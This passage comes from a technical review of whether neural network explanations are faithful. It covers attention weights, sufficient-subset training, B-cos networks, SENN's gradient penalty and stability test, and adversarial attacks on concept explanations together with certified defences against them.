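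Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They conceded that their results should worry anyone who hopes to find a model's one true explanation in its attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the two papers differ in their assumptions, because Jain and Wallace mostly assume that similar decisions on similar inputs require similar reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter compare whole models that make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg also find a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness unhelpful, since someone can nearly always find a counterexample. They would prefer to know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

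Jain and Wallace saw more promise in designs such as the rationale network of Lei and colleagues, where a selector picks words from the input and a predictor sees only those words. But the selector is also a learned function, and it may encode the answer in which words it picks.

### Attention in current language models

Researchers still disagree about whether the dispute is over. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe it as resolved. They say attention gives a partial signal that researchers must check by intervening on the model. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with settling the matter, though that paper left the answer open. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, call the question contested.

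Some applied work still presents attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences of a legal case that receive the most attention. It repeats the argument that an explanation need not be the only one, but also removes the highlighted sentences to see whether the predictions change.

Modern language models have many attention components, called heads, in each of many layers, so there is no single set of attention weights to show as an explanation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that averaging the weights across heads can be quite inaccurate. In one example, a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated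 parts of the text.

They therefore learned how much each head should count. They deleted random parts of many texts, measured how much less likely the model's original answer became, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict these effects. For a new text, the method only combines the attention weights using these coefficients. It performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every text, with far less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses 1,152 attention values per image region, one from each head, to predict the effect of blocking that region.

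*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two methods as standard for explaining transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One combines attention across all the layers, and the other traces the score back through the whole network, including the parts outside attention. Both treat attention as a measurement that needs calibrating, much as sceptics recommend for any explanation module.

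Other recent results show how little raw attention can reveal. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model was told not to use a certain word. When the model was especially likely to use the word, attention to that word averaged 0.011 if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if the model avoided it. Attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which doesn't directly show whether the model uses the information.

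Dangal and Shakya increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, because they suspected that these tokens help models keep track of context. Average attention on them rose by 16% to 24%, but two models did no better, one seemed to do worse, and the fourth had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that attention weights mostly describe the computation rather than control it.

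The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. In one model, attention rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and the increase was confirmed only for words five positions back, whereas the models' behaviour was tested over distances of 40 to 90. The result shows that a small, uniform boost to attention didn't help, but particular heads may still matter a great deal.

### Whether training can remove the freedom

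Supporters of SENN have a good reply to both the proof and the attention experiments. The proof assumes that only the prediction constrains the weights, and the attention networks were trained only to predict. SENN adds a gradient penalty, which compares the relevance scores with the slope of the output. Two networks that compute the same function have the same slope, so if their concepts are also the same, the penalty can distinguish scores of (2, −1) from scores of (−3, 7) even though accuracy can't.

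Hammer and colleagues give a small demonstration of a related penalty. For each training example, they use that example's weights to predict the network's output at nearby points, and penalise the difference between the predicted and actual outputs. On artificial data, the weights for the two features changed from almost zero to 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true effects of 0.667 and 0.905. The error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. Across a public collection of real datasets, the network separated the classes better on average with the penalty than without it.

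The freedom is therefore an avoidable flaw of weighted sums. But the demonstration had only two features, and the researchers knew their true effects. For real data they did not know the true effects, so they measured fidelity using the same quantity that the penalty reduces. Whether such a penalty removes enough of the freedom in a larger network has to be tested on that network.

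## The view that an explanation should make a claim that can be tested

An explanation can be tested only if it makes a definite claim. A relevance score doesn't, since it may or may not predict how the output would change if the concept changed. Some researchers therefore start with a statement that has an exact meaning, such as "these features are enough to determine the prediction". They build or train the network so that the statement tends to be true, then count how often it is false, as they would count wrong predictions.

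### Sufficient subsets

Bassan and colleagues explain each prediction with a sufficient subset, a set of input features that keeps the prediction unchanged when the other features are altered in a stated way. For a handwritten digit that the network classifies as a 7, the explanation is a list of pixels. It means the network will still output "7" as long as those pixels keep their values. This is a statement about the network, so it can be true even if the digit is really a 1.

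There are three forms of sufficiency, which differ in what happens to the other features:

- Baseline sufficiency sets them to fixed values, such as black for pixels or a special mask token for words. The prediction has to survive that one change.
- Probabilistic sufficiency draws them at random from a stated distribution. The prediction has to survive with at least a stated probability.
- Robust sufficiency lets them take any values within a distance ε of the originals. The prediction has to survive every such change.

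The robust form is the strictest within its range, but it covers only small changes if ε is small. The whole input is always sufficient because nothing is left to alter. A subset is therefore informative only if it leaves out much of the input.

### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Post-hoc methods have to search for sufficient subsets. Anchors and SIS, two well-known methods, do this by repeatedly altering the input and rerunning the network. The search space is enormous, since a 784-pixel MNIST image has about 1.6 × 10²⁴ different sets of 11 pixels.

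Bassan and colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, no efficient method is likely to find the smallest subset in every case. For baseline sufficiency the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows how to solve it efficiently in general. The robust version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and the probabilistic version is NP^PP-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that both of these classes contain harder problems. The versions differ in difficulty because checking a candidate subset takes different amounts of computation. A baseline check takes one run of the network, while a robust check has to rule out every permitted change and a probabilistic check has to count how many possible changes alter the prediction.

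Finding a subset close to the smallest size is also hard. With n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a baseline or probabilistic subset within a factor of n^(1−c) of the smallest, for any c above zero. The whole input is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty subset, so in the worst case an efficient method can guarantee little improvement over returning the whole input. For robust subsets, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1/2−c) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

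These theorems concern the worst case and don't determine how long practical shortcuts take. Training produces a different network, so it doesn't solve the problem for a given one. Small subsets are more often sufficient in the new network, but its explanations may be neither sufficient nor the smallest possible.

### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues call their method sufficient subset training (SST). For each training example, it runs the network twice:

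1. The network reads the input x and outputs a prediction, along with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the subset.
2. The training procedure builds a second input, which keeps the subset and alters everything else. The same network makes a prediction from this second input.

The second input depends on the form of sufficiency. For the robust form, an adversarial attack produces the changes. It starts from a random point within the permitted range and takes ten small steps, each in a direction that makes the correct answer less likely.

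Training then reduces a loss with three terms:

> L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the original input. The second penalises predictions on the altered input that differ from the network's original prediction. The third penalises the sum of the feature scores, which favours small subsets. The experiments used a λ of 1 and a tuned value of ξ. A higher ξ gives smaller subsets that are less often sufficient.

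The second run roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and the attacks add more. Robust training took about four times as long as standard training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Once trained, the network produces an explanation almost instantly.

The table shows how often the explanations passed the test they were trained for. IMDB contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

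| Dataset | Form of sufficiency | Share of input kept | Explanations that passed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| IMDB | Baseline | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| IMDB | Probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
| SNLI | Baseline | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |
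| SNLI | Probabilistic | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |

The MNIST result looks remarkable because 1.42% of an image is only about 11 pixels. On ImageNet, nearly one explanation in five was false and the network lost 4.7 points of accuracy. The text explanations were more reliable but much longer, and highlighting half of a review doesn't narrow down the reason much.

SST compared well with post-hoc methods, though it wasn't best on every measure. On ImageNet, Anchors passed more often (88.94%) but kept 20.29% of the image, while SIS kept only 0.15% and passed less often (77.32%). These methods took about two to four minutes per image, compared with about a ten-thousandth of a second for SST. On SNLI, SST was much more reliable, passing the baseline test 95.88% of the time, compared with 49.29% for SIS, the best post-hoc method.

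### How much the scores establish

The post-hoc methods explained standard networks trained only to predict, while the SST networks were trained on the same kinds of alteration that the test used. The comparison therefore can't show whether SST is better at finding subsets or whether its networks are easier to explain. Running SIS on an SST network would help separate these possibilities. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between complete systems, since each system provides both the network and the explanation.

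The robust scores are also upper bounds, because a permitted change might alter the prediction even when a ten-step attack fails to find one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) instead uses a verifier, a program that can prove that no change within the permitted range alters the prediction. Repeated queries to the verifier can shrink a subset until no feature can be dropped, although a smaller subset of different features may still exist. These proofs take so much computation that researchers have mostly produced them for simple models and small networks.

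A more serious problem is that the robust test changes the image very little. It moves each unselected pixel by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the digit stays easy to read. If changes of that size to every pixel don't alter a network's prediction, even an empty subset is robustly sufficient. Training against attacks encourages this kind of resistance. Interpreting a score of 99.28% therefore requires knowing how often the empty subset passes, which Bassan and colleagues don't report in their tables.

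In a harsher test on MNIST, they kept the 11 or so chosen pixels and turned all the others black. The network kept its prediction in only 11.82% of cases. With ten digits, a network that always output the same class would do about as well. They reasonably suggest that mostly black images are too unlike the training data. Even so, the chosen pixels determine the prediction only while the other 773 stay nearly unchanged.

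A network trained with black as the baseline did much better on this test, with its subsets passing 96.52% of the time. They also passed the robust test 98.91% of the time. But they contained 23.69% of the pixels, about 17 times as many, and accuracy fell by 1.26 points. On CIFAR-10, when the unselected pixels were replaced with random values from the full range, the subsets contained about half the image and still passed only 15.95% of the time. When the random values stayed within 0.12 of the originals, subsets containing 9.4% of the pixels passed 87.92% of the time. A sufficiency score therefore means little without a description of the changes to the unselected pixels that it covers.

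Features can also be sufficient without being the ones the network relied on most. When the authors reduced ξ almost to zero in the MNIST network with the black baseline, the subsets settled at about half the pixels. They believe that the explanation module had barely changed from its random starting values, and that an arbitrary half of the image was probably enough to preserve the prediction. Such a subset could pass the test without identifying anything important.

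The choice of pixels could even encode the answer by itself. The explanation module receives the whole image before selecting pixels, and distinguishing ten digits takes only ten recognisable patterns, far fewer than 11 pixels can form. Such a code would add little in the robust MNIST network, because its second run still shows nearly the whole digit. The risk is greater with a black baseline, where the network could learn to classify a certain pattern of surviving pixels as "7". None of the sufficiency scores could detect this, because a subset that encodes the answer would also preserve the prediction.

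Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, found this problem in related networks. They created data in which the sign of one feature determined which other features mattered, so every correct explanation had to include that feature. Two earlier designs, INVASE and L2X, included it only about 51% and 58% of the time, respectively. Both replace unselected features with zero, so they could leave the feature out whenever it was negative, for example, and the zero would then signal a negative value. Hide&Seek replaces unselected features with random draws from their usual values, which are harder to use as a signal, and in its median run it included the feature every time. Ellinson and colleagues didn't test SST, but its baseline form uses the same kind of fixed replacement as INVASE and L2X.

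The method was less reliable on business records. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next step in cases such as loan applications and IT support tickets. They tested each explanation by replacing the unselected values with uniform random ones. Across four datasets, 41% to 67% of explanations passed, or 61% to 81% when they considered only small penalties on explanation size. Anchors gave a sufficient explanation within ten minutes in at most 16% of cases. A user of the new method would still get a false explanation at least 19% of the time, but would know the error rate.

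### B-cos networks

SST tests a statement about altered inputs. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) chose a statement about the original input, that each output is exactly a weighted sum of the input values. They guaranteed this by changing the basic calculation inside the network, without adding a separate explanation module.

The weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes depends on the length of the input x, the length of the weights w, and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of its weights at 1 and shrinks the result when the two point in different directions:

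> output = (w·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With the common choice of B = 2, the unit multiplies the linear result by the size of the cosine. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. The linear result is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A linear unit with weights (0.6, 0) would give the same output for this input.

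The same holds for a whole layer. Once the input is known, each cosine is just a number, and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives a single matrix for the network:

> f(x) = W_L(a_L) × … × W₂(a₂) × W₁(x) × x = W(x)·x

Here a₂ is the input to the second layer and a_L is the input to the last. Each row of W(x) contains one class's weights for all the input values. Multiplying the weights by the values gives each pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the class score. Ji and colleagues group B-cos networks with SENN because both weight the input by coefficients that depend on it. SENN constrains those coefficients with a training penalty, while B-cos networks do so through their architecture.

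*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, points out that many standard networks are also linear once the input is known, so they too have an exact matrix. But their weights don't generally line up with the input. Standard networks also add constants called biases, which don't belong to any pixel, so the pixels' contributions don't account for the whole score. B-cos networks leave out the biases.

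Training aligns the weights with the input because each unit's output is limited. Since the weights have length 1, the output can't exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that maximum only if the weights and the input point in the same direction. The training loss falls when the correct class gets a higher score, which requires large outputs, so the weights come to match the patterns that mark the class. A higher B reduces the output more when the match is poor. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4% as B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, while the explanations became better at picking out the relevant parts of an image.

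The resulting weights can be displayed as a colour picture that often resembles the object. To make this possible, the network receives each colour value and its complement, such as r and 1 − r for red. Otherwise black pixels, whose values are all zero, could never contribute to a score.

The pictures have helped researchers find odd behaviour, such as internal units that responded to watermarks, but they are easy to overrate. Training pushes the weights to look like the input, so the resemblance makes an explanation more plausible without adding evidence that it is faithful. The evidence for faithfulness is the equation f(x) = W(x)·x, which would hold even if the picture looked like noise.

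### Tests of where the evidence comes from

Böhle and colleagues tested their explanations with a "grid pointing game". They arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to a class fell on the image of that class. An explanation that spread the contribution evenly over the grid would score 11%. The explanations from the converted standard architectures scored close to the maximum, and none of the post-hoc methods did better, whether applied to the B-cos networks or to standard ones.

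Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, report scores for one small image network. A standard version scored 21.4% when they multiplied its own exact weights by the input, compared with 87.4% for a B-cos version trained from scratch. They then converted a standard network by setting B to 2 and training it further. Removing the biases made a large difference to the converted network's score, which was 87.6% without them and 47.2% with them, at almost the same accuracy.

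The original grids made the game easier because they contained only images that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. An explanation could also score 100% while highlighting the wrong part of the right image. The score depends on the network as well as the explanation, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the network used evidence from the wrong image.

Results were weaker on a medical task where the relevant area was small. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) scored explanations by how far they overlapped with the marked areas, with 100 as a perfect match. The built-in explanation scored 1.6, and a modified B-cos network reached 4.6. GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces coarse heat maps, scored 15.6 on a standard network. Part of the gap probably arises because B-cos explanations highlight scattered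 pixels, while GradCAM highlights whole regions. The two were close on the share of the highlighting that fell inside the marked areas, at 13.2% and 14.1%.

### Accuracy and newer models

On ImageNet, the accuracy of the first B-cos networks ranged from 0.6 points above to 1.9 points below that of standard networks, and they took up to 60% longer to train and run. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes later versions that exceeded 80% accuracy. Arya and colleagues reduced training time by converting pretrained networks, which on average needed about a fifth as long to match the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch. The table shows some of their ImageNet results.

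| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L with convolutional layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

Of the twelve converted networks, five became more accurate, one stayed the same and six became less accurate. The gains may come partly from the extra training, which lasted up to 90 passes through the data. The largest loss, 3.6 points, was in the network that had been most accurate before conversion, so the small average loss may not hold for stronger models.

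Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When they explained how well a whole image matched a phrase, the contributions were spread widely across the image. They got much sharper explanations by giving more weight to the regions that best matched the phrase. Those explanations describe the reweighted match, so they are not exact accounts of the model's ordinary output.

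Later papers apply the design to image generators, as in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), and to language models. *B-cos GNNs* describes B-cos language models as competitive with standard ones. *FaCT* (2025) adds layers that extract concepts, then uses the exact weights to trace how much each concept contributed to the output. Exactness is harder to preserve in transformers, which add position information to each part of the input. Some of the output comes from that added information, so the pixels' contributions alone no longer add up to the full score.

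### An exact explanation of one input

The matrix W(x) explains the output for x, and it changes with the input. In the example above, the input was (3, 4), the output was 1.8, and the exact weights were (0.6, 0). According to those weights, the second input value contributed nothing. But if it rises from 4 to 5, the output falls to about 1.54, because the input points further away from the unit's weights. The second value affects the output through the cosine, and the explanation includes the cosine's value for this input but doesn't show how that value would change.

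In a B-cos transformer, Böhle and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed numbers within W(x), the matrix that summarises the network's computation for a given input. The contributions calculated from W(x) therefore reflect how much each part of the image counted, but they don't show why the network attended to those parts.

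## Do the weights describe the model near the input, and do they stay stable?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed SENN's gradient penalty to make explanations local and stable. The penalty improves locality considerably, but even when it is zero, there is no fixed limit on how fast the weights can change.

### What the gradient penalty measures

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the penalty as the distance between two slopes:

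> L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − J_h(x)ᵀθ(x)‖

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each input value changes. J_h(x) is a table of the same rates for the concepts, with one row per concept and one column per input value. Multiplying its transpose J_h(x)ᵀ (the table with rows and columns swapped) by the weights gives the gradient f would have if the weights stayed fixed. Double bars around a list of numbers mean its length, which is the square root of the sum of the numbers' squares.

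Because f(x) = θ(x)·h(x), the product rule of calculus splits the true gradient into two parts:

> ∇f(x) = J_h(x)ᵀθ(x) + J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)

The first part comes from the changing concepts and the second from the changing weights, whose slopes are in the table J_θ(x). Subtracting the first part leaves

> L_θ = ‖J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)‖

The penalty therefore applies only to weight changes that affect the output. A change in one weight counts in proportion to the value of its concept, and changes that cancel out in the sum are not penalized.

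In the earlier pair of scans, the outline's weight fell from 2 to 1.5, so the second scan's output was 0.85 instead of the 1.3 that fixed weights would have given. The difference of 0.45 is the fall in the weight, 0.5, times the second scan's outline value, 0.9. The penalty discourages weight changes like this one. But the penalty at the first scan would have been zero if the weights had begun to move in the direction (−5, 8), because moving them that way leaves that scan's output unchanged.

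The penalty does catch the crude trick in which a network puts its whole answer F(x) into the weight of a concept that always equals 1. Because that concept's gradient is always zero, the penalty becomes ‖∇F(x)‖, which is zero only where the answer is not changing.

### Zero penalty with raw inputs as concepts

Suppose that the concepts are the raw inputs, so h(x) = x, and that training has somehow reduced the penalty to zero everywhere. The slope of each concept with respect to its own input is 1, so a zero penalty means θ(x) = ∇f(x). The weights are then exactly the slopes of the output. Putting this into f(x) = θ(x)·x gives

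> f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

This equation restricts which functions the network can compute. Multiply the input by a positive number t and consider f(tx)/t. Its rate of change as t varies is

> [∇f(tx)·(tx) − f(tx)] / t² = 0

So f(tx)/t is constant, which means f(tx) = t·f(x). Doubling every input must double the output, which rules out even simple functions such as x₁x₂. The weights also stay the same along any straight line outwards from zero. If the weights are continuous at zero, they must agree there across all these lines, so they are the same everywhere and the network is an ordinary linear regression.

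The function f(x) = ‖x‖, the length of the input, does this. Its gradient is x/‖x‖, so the weights for the input (3, 4) are (0.6, 0.8), and the contributions add up to the output, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient doesn't exist.

The inputs (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are about 0.014 apart, and both have an output of 0.01. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ by 90 degrees, so the explanation gives all the credit to the first feature for one input and to the second feature for the other. The angle is the same when both inputs are ten times closer to zero. Zero is also the average case in most of the tables Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, because they rescaled every column in those tables to have an average of zero.

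Both explanations are correct because the slope of f changes, but each holds only in a tiny neighbourhood. SENN's formal stability condition allows this everywhere except at zero, because the limit on how fast the weights change can differ between inputs. At 0.01 from zero, the limit has to be about 100.

### Overlapping concepts

Learned concepts bring a further problem, because two of them may measure the same thing. If h₁(x) and h₂(x) both equal c(x) for every input, then

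> f(x) = (θ₁(x) + θ₂(x))·c(x)
>
> L_θ = |c(x)| × ‖∇(θ₁(x) + θ₂(x))‖

In both lines, the two weights appear only as a sum. If that sum is always 2, the penalty is zero however the network divides it. The weights could be (2, 0) for one scan, (0, 2) for the next and (−50, 52) for a third, and a reader would take the third explanation to mean that one concept counted heavily against the diagnosis. Exact duplicates are probably rare, but concepts that nearly always rise and fall together leave the network almost as much freedom to vary the weights. SENN's training encourages sparse concepts partly to limit this overlap, but it doesn't rule it out.

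The penalty works much better when the concepts are distinct, meaning that no concept's slope at x is a combination of the other concepts' slopes. Only one set of weights then gives a zero penalty at x, which removes the freedom behind the earlier proof that many sets of weights fit one prediction. These weights correctly predict how the output responds to a small enough change in the input, which an unconstrained weighted sum doesn't guarantee. In practice, training lowers the penalty only at the training inputs, and seldom to exactly zero. A slope at one point also doesn't show how far from that point it holds.

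*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) uses networks that follow a single linear rule within each region of the input space, so the gradient is constant inside a region. The method calculates a distance within which an input provably stays in its region, and trains the network to increase that distance. The paper distinguishes this stability from resistance to attack, because a stable gradient can still be large, in which case a small change to the input changes the output a lot. The penalty of Hammer and colleagues, which compares predicted and actual outputs at nearby points, also covers more than a single point but gives no guarantee about the points it doesn't sample.

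### SENN's stability test

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input x for the input x′ that maximises a ratio:

> L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The ratio is the change in the weights divided by the change in the concepts, so a low value means that the weights vary slowly. Post-hoc methods have no concepts of their own, so for them the ratio is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input.

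The SENN paper compared SENN with seven post-hoc methods, including LIME and SHAP, and SENN had consistently and substantially lower ratios. A stronger gradient penalty made the weights more stable on COMPAS and on a breast cancer dataset. The paper describes a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy too. It also shows the explanations for two COMPAS defendants whose records differ only in whether they are marked as African American. These were more consistent with each other when SENN was trained with the penalty.

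The ratios are hard to compare across methods. If an engineer multiplies every concept value by 10 and divides every weight by 10, the contributions and predictions stay the same, but SENN's ratio falls by a factor of 100. This problem doesn't arise where SENN used the raw columns of a table as its concepts, because both ratios then have the same denominator. But the numerators still differ, because SENN's uses weights and SHAP's uses contributions. A linear regression has constant weights and therefore a ratio of zero, but its contributions change whenever the inputs do, so SHAP would get a worse score for explaining the same stable model.

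The search for the highest ratio also differed between methods. For SENN, the search could follow the exact slope of the ratio. For the other methods, it used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input, and it was limited to 40 tries for LIME and 200 for the rest. A weaker search tends to find a lower maximum, so this difference probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are.

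A more serious flaw is that the ratio divides by the change in the concepts. If a small change to the image changes the concepts a lot but leaves the weights the same, SENN's score improves. A network with constant weights scores a perfect zero however much its concepts change. *Gaussian Process Regression with Local Explanation* (2020), which reuses the ratio, doesn't calculate it for models with constant weights because their scores are "obviously zero". SENN's approach to stability is still used. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) trains with the same loss and cites the local stability of the relevance scores as one source of its model's explainability.

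### An attack on the concepts

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this flaw. They used the original SENN code to train a network with 12 concepts on MNIST digits. They then changed each pixel by up to 0.3, in many small steps, to bring the concept values of one digit close to those of another without changing the predicted label.

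In Zheng and colleagues' main example, an altered 9 still looks like a 9 and the network still labels it 9, but its concept values are close to those of a 2. They had expected the weights to change as if the network had received a 2, but the weights barely changed, and they couldn't explain why. A 9 and a 2 can therefore have similar concept values and still get different labels, so the different labels must come largely from the weights. The concepts then affect the label less than a reader of the explanation would assume.

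The attack worked across the test set. It typically brought an image's concept values closer to those of a different digit than a natural image's values were to those of the nearest other image of the same digit. The attack used only 100 randomly chosen targets, whereas the comparison for natural images searched the whole test set for the closest match.

Their second target was a network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes, or typical digits. Its concepts are the distances to the prototypes and its weights are constant, so its stability ratio is zero for every input. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype, also a 2. The attack increased that distance to 1.29 and made a 0 the nearest prototype, at 0.94. The network still output 2, so a user would see a prediction of 2 explained by a resemblance to a 0. Across the attacked test set, images were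 about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the nearest wrong digit.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that SENN's stability condition covers only the weights, and that covering the concepts may be more important. They propose training the concept encoder on attacked images, or extending the condition so that the concepts can't change much when the input changes only slightly.

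### Making the concepts robust

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tried the first remedy on concept bottleneck models. These models learn to predict concepts that people have labelled in the training data, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Sinha and colleagues attacked models for digits, bird species and knee X-rays. One attack erased a concept from the explanation while keeping the answer the same, another added false concepts, and a third did both. In a medical example, an attack sharply raises the value for bone spurs without changing the severity grade, which could lead a doctor to recommend treatment for a problem the patient doesn't have.

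Their defence slightly alters each training image to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the correct concepts anyway. The table shows how often the erasure attack succeeded.

| Training method | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and answer together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then answer | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Best version of the defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

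The knee result is impressive, though an attack counted there only if it moved a concept's value by more than 2. The defence did less against the combined attack. For birds, it raised the overlap between the concepts listed before and after the attack from 0.20 to 0.54, where 1 means identical lists, so nearly half of the concepts across the two lists still appeared in only one. Training for the defence also used alterations much like those in the test, so a different attack might do better.

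Labelled concepts do seem to help against some kinds of tampering. *Birds look like cars* (2025) finds that manipulating a prototype network's prototypes can mislead its users, but that the same manipulation fails on concept bottleneck models because their training on labelled concepts is stricter. That attack changes the model itself, whereas Sinha and colleagues succeeded by altering the input, so the two results are compatible.

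Concepts can be unstable without any attacker. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) applied 15 ordinary kinds of corruption to photographs, including noise, blur and weather effects, and used the same overlap measure to compare the active concepts before and after. For an existing model that scores concepts by how well the image matches their names, overlap fell as low as 0.3 under noise. Their own model arranges concepts in a curved space, where the region for a general concept such as "animal" contains the regions for specific ones such as "dog". Its overlap was about 0.3 higher on average, and it was more accurate under 13 of the 15 corruptions. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The existing model gives each concept a graded score, so they had to set a cut-off for which concepts counted as active, and a tiny change in a score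 near the cut-off could switch a concept between active and inactive.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether predicting through concepts makes a network's *answers* more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, trace the disagreement to different kinds of disturbance. They made controlled changes to images with an image generator, either shifting the generator's internal code slightly or switching named attributes on or off. On bird images, the concept model changed its prediction more often than a standard network at every strength of both disturbances, but only the difference for five switched attributes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On an easier task with ten classes, both models almost never changed their predictions.

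The number of concepts had no consistent effect either. With 27 concepts and the largest number of switches, the concept model changed its prediction slightly less often than the standard network (9.29% against 9.42%). With 36 concepts, it did so slightly more often (3.11% against 2.65%). When Zhang and colleagues searched for harmful changes, the concept model was more robust than the standard network to changes in the generator's code, but less robust to changes in the attributes. They conclude that interpretability and robustness are separate goals. Their images were all artificial. They also added the concept layer to networks that were already trained, so models that learn concepts from the start may behave differently.

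Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of flipped concepts was a poor guide to whether the prediction would change. How far the model's concept scores moved was a better guide, probably because the model hardly uses some of the concepts. An overlap score that counts every concept equally can therefore exaggerate the importance of a change.

### Certified stability

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter some part of the explanation.

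*Towards Automating Model Explanations with Certified Robustness Guarantees*, by Huai, Liu and colleagues, builds a robustness certificate into a self-explaining network based on prototypes. The method replaces each pixel with a range of permitted values and calculates the resulting range at every layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. These calculations eventually give a range for each concept's importance score. If the lowest possible score among the top few concepts is above the highest possible score among the rest, no permitted change to the pixels can alter which concepts are on top. Training penalises the network when the ranges overlap.

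On MNIST, with a permitted change of 0.5 per pixel, the average overlap between the top concepts before and after an attack was 0.89 with this training and 0.79 without it. With a permitted change of 1.0, it was 0.85 and 0.70. The paper says once that a lower overlap is better, which must be a slip, since it presents the higher figures as the improvement. These results cover only one attack, and the tables don't give the share of images that received a certificate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 1.0 would allow an attacker to replace the digit with any other, and an explanation that stayed the same would be a bad sign. Huai and colleagues object that SENN stabilises only its relevance scores, but their own experiments also certify only the importance scores. They suggest that the same technique could cover the distances to the prototypes.

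In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) show how to certify explanations from any method that scores pixels, which would include a SENN that uses pixels as its concepts. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, compute an explanation for each and mark the pixels with the highest scores. A pixel gets a certificate if they can be statistically confident that it has the same status, marked or unmarked, in more than 75% of noisy copies. The certificate covers a majority vote over noisy copies, so the explanation computed from the original image alone may still be unstable.

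The guarantee is also narrow: in their main experiments, it covers any change to the image with a total length of up to 0.10. An ImageNet picture of the size they used has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of that size spread evenly over the picture would move each value by only about 0.0003. Even so, when they applied 12 post-hoc methods directly to the pixels, most of the gradient-based ones had almost no certifiable pixels.

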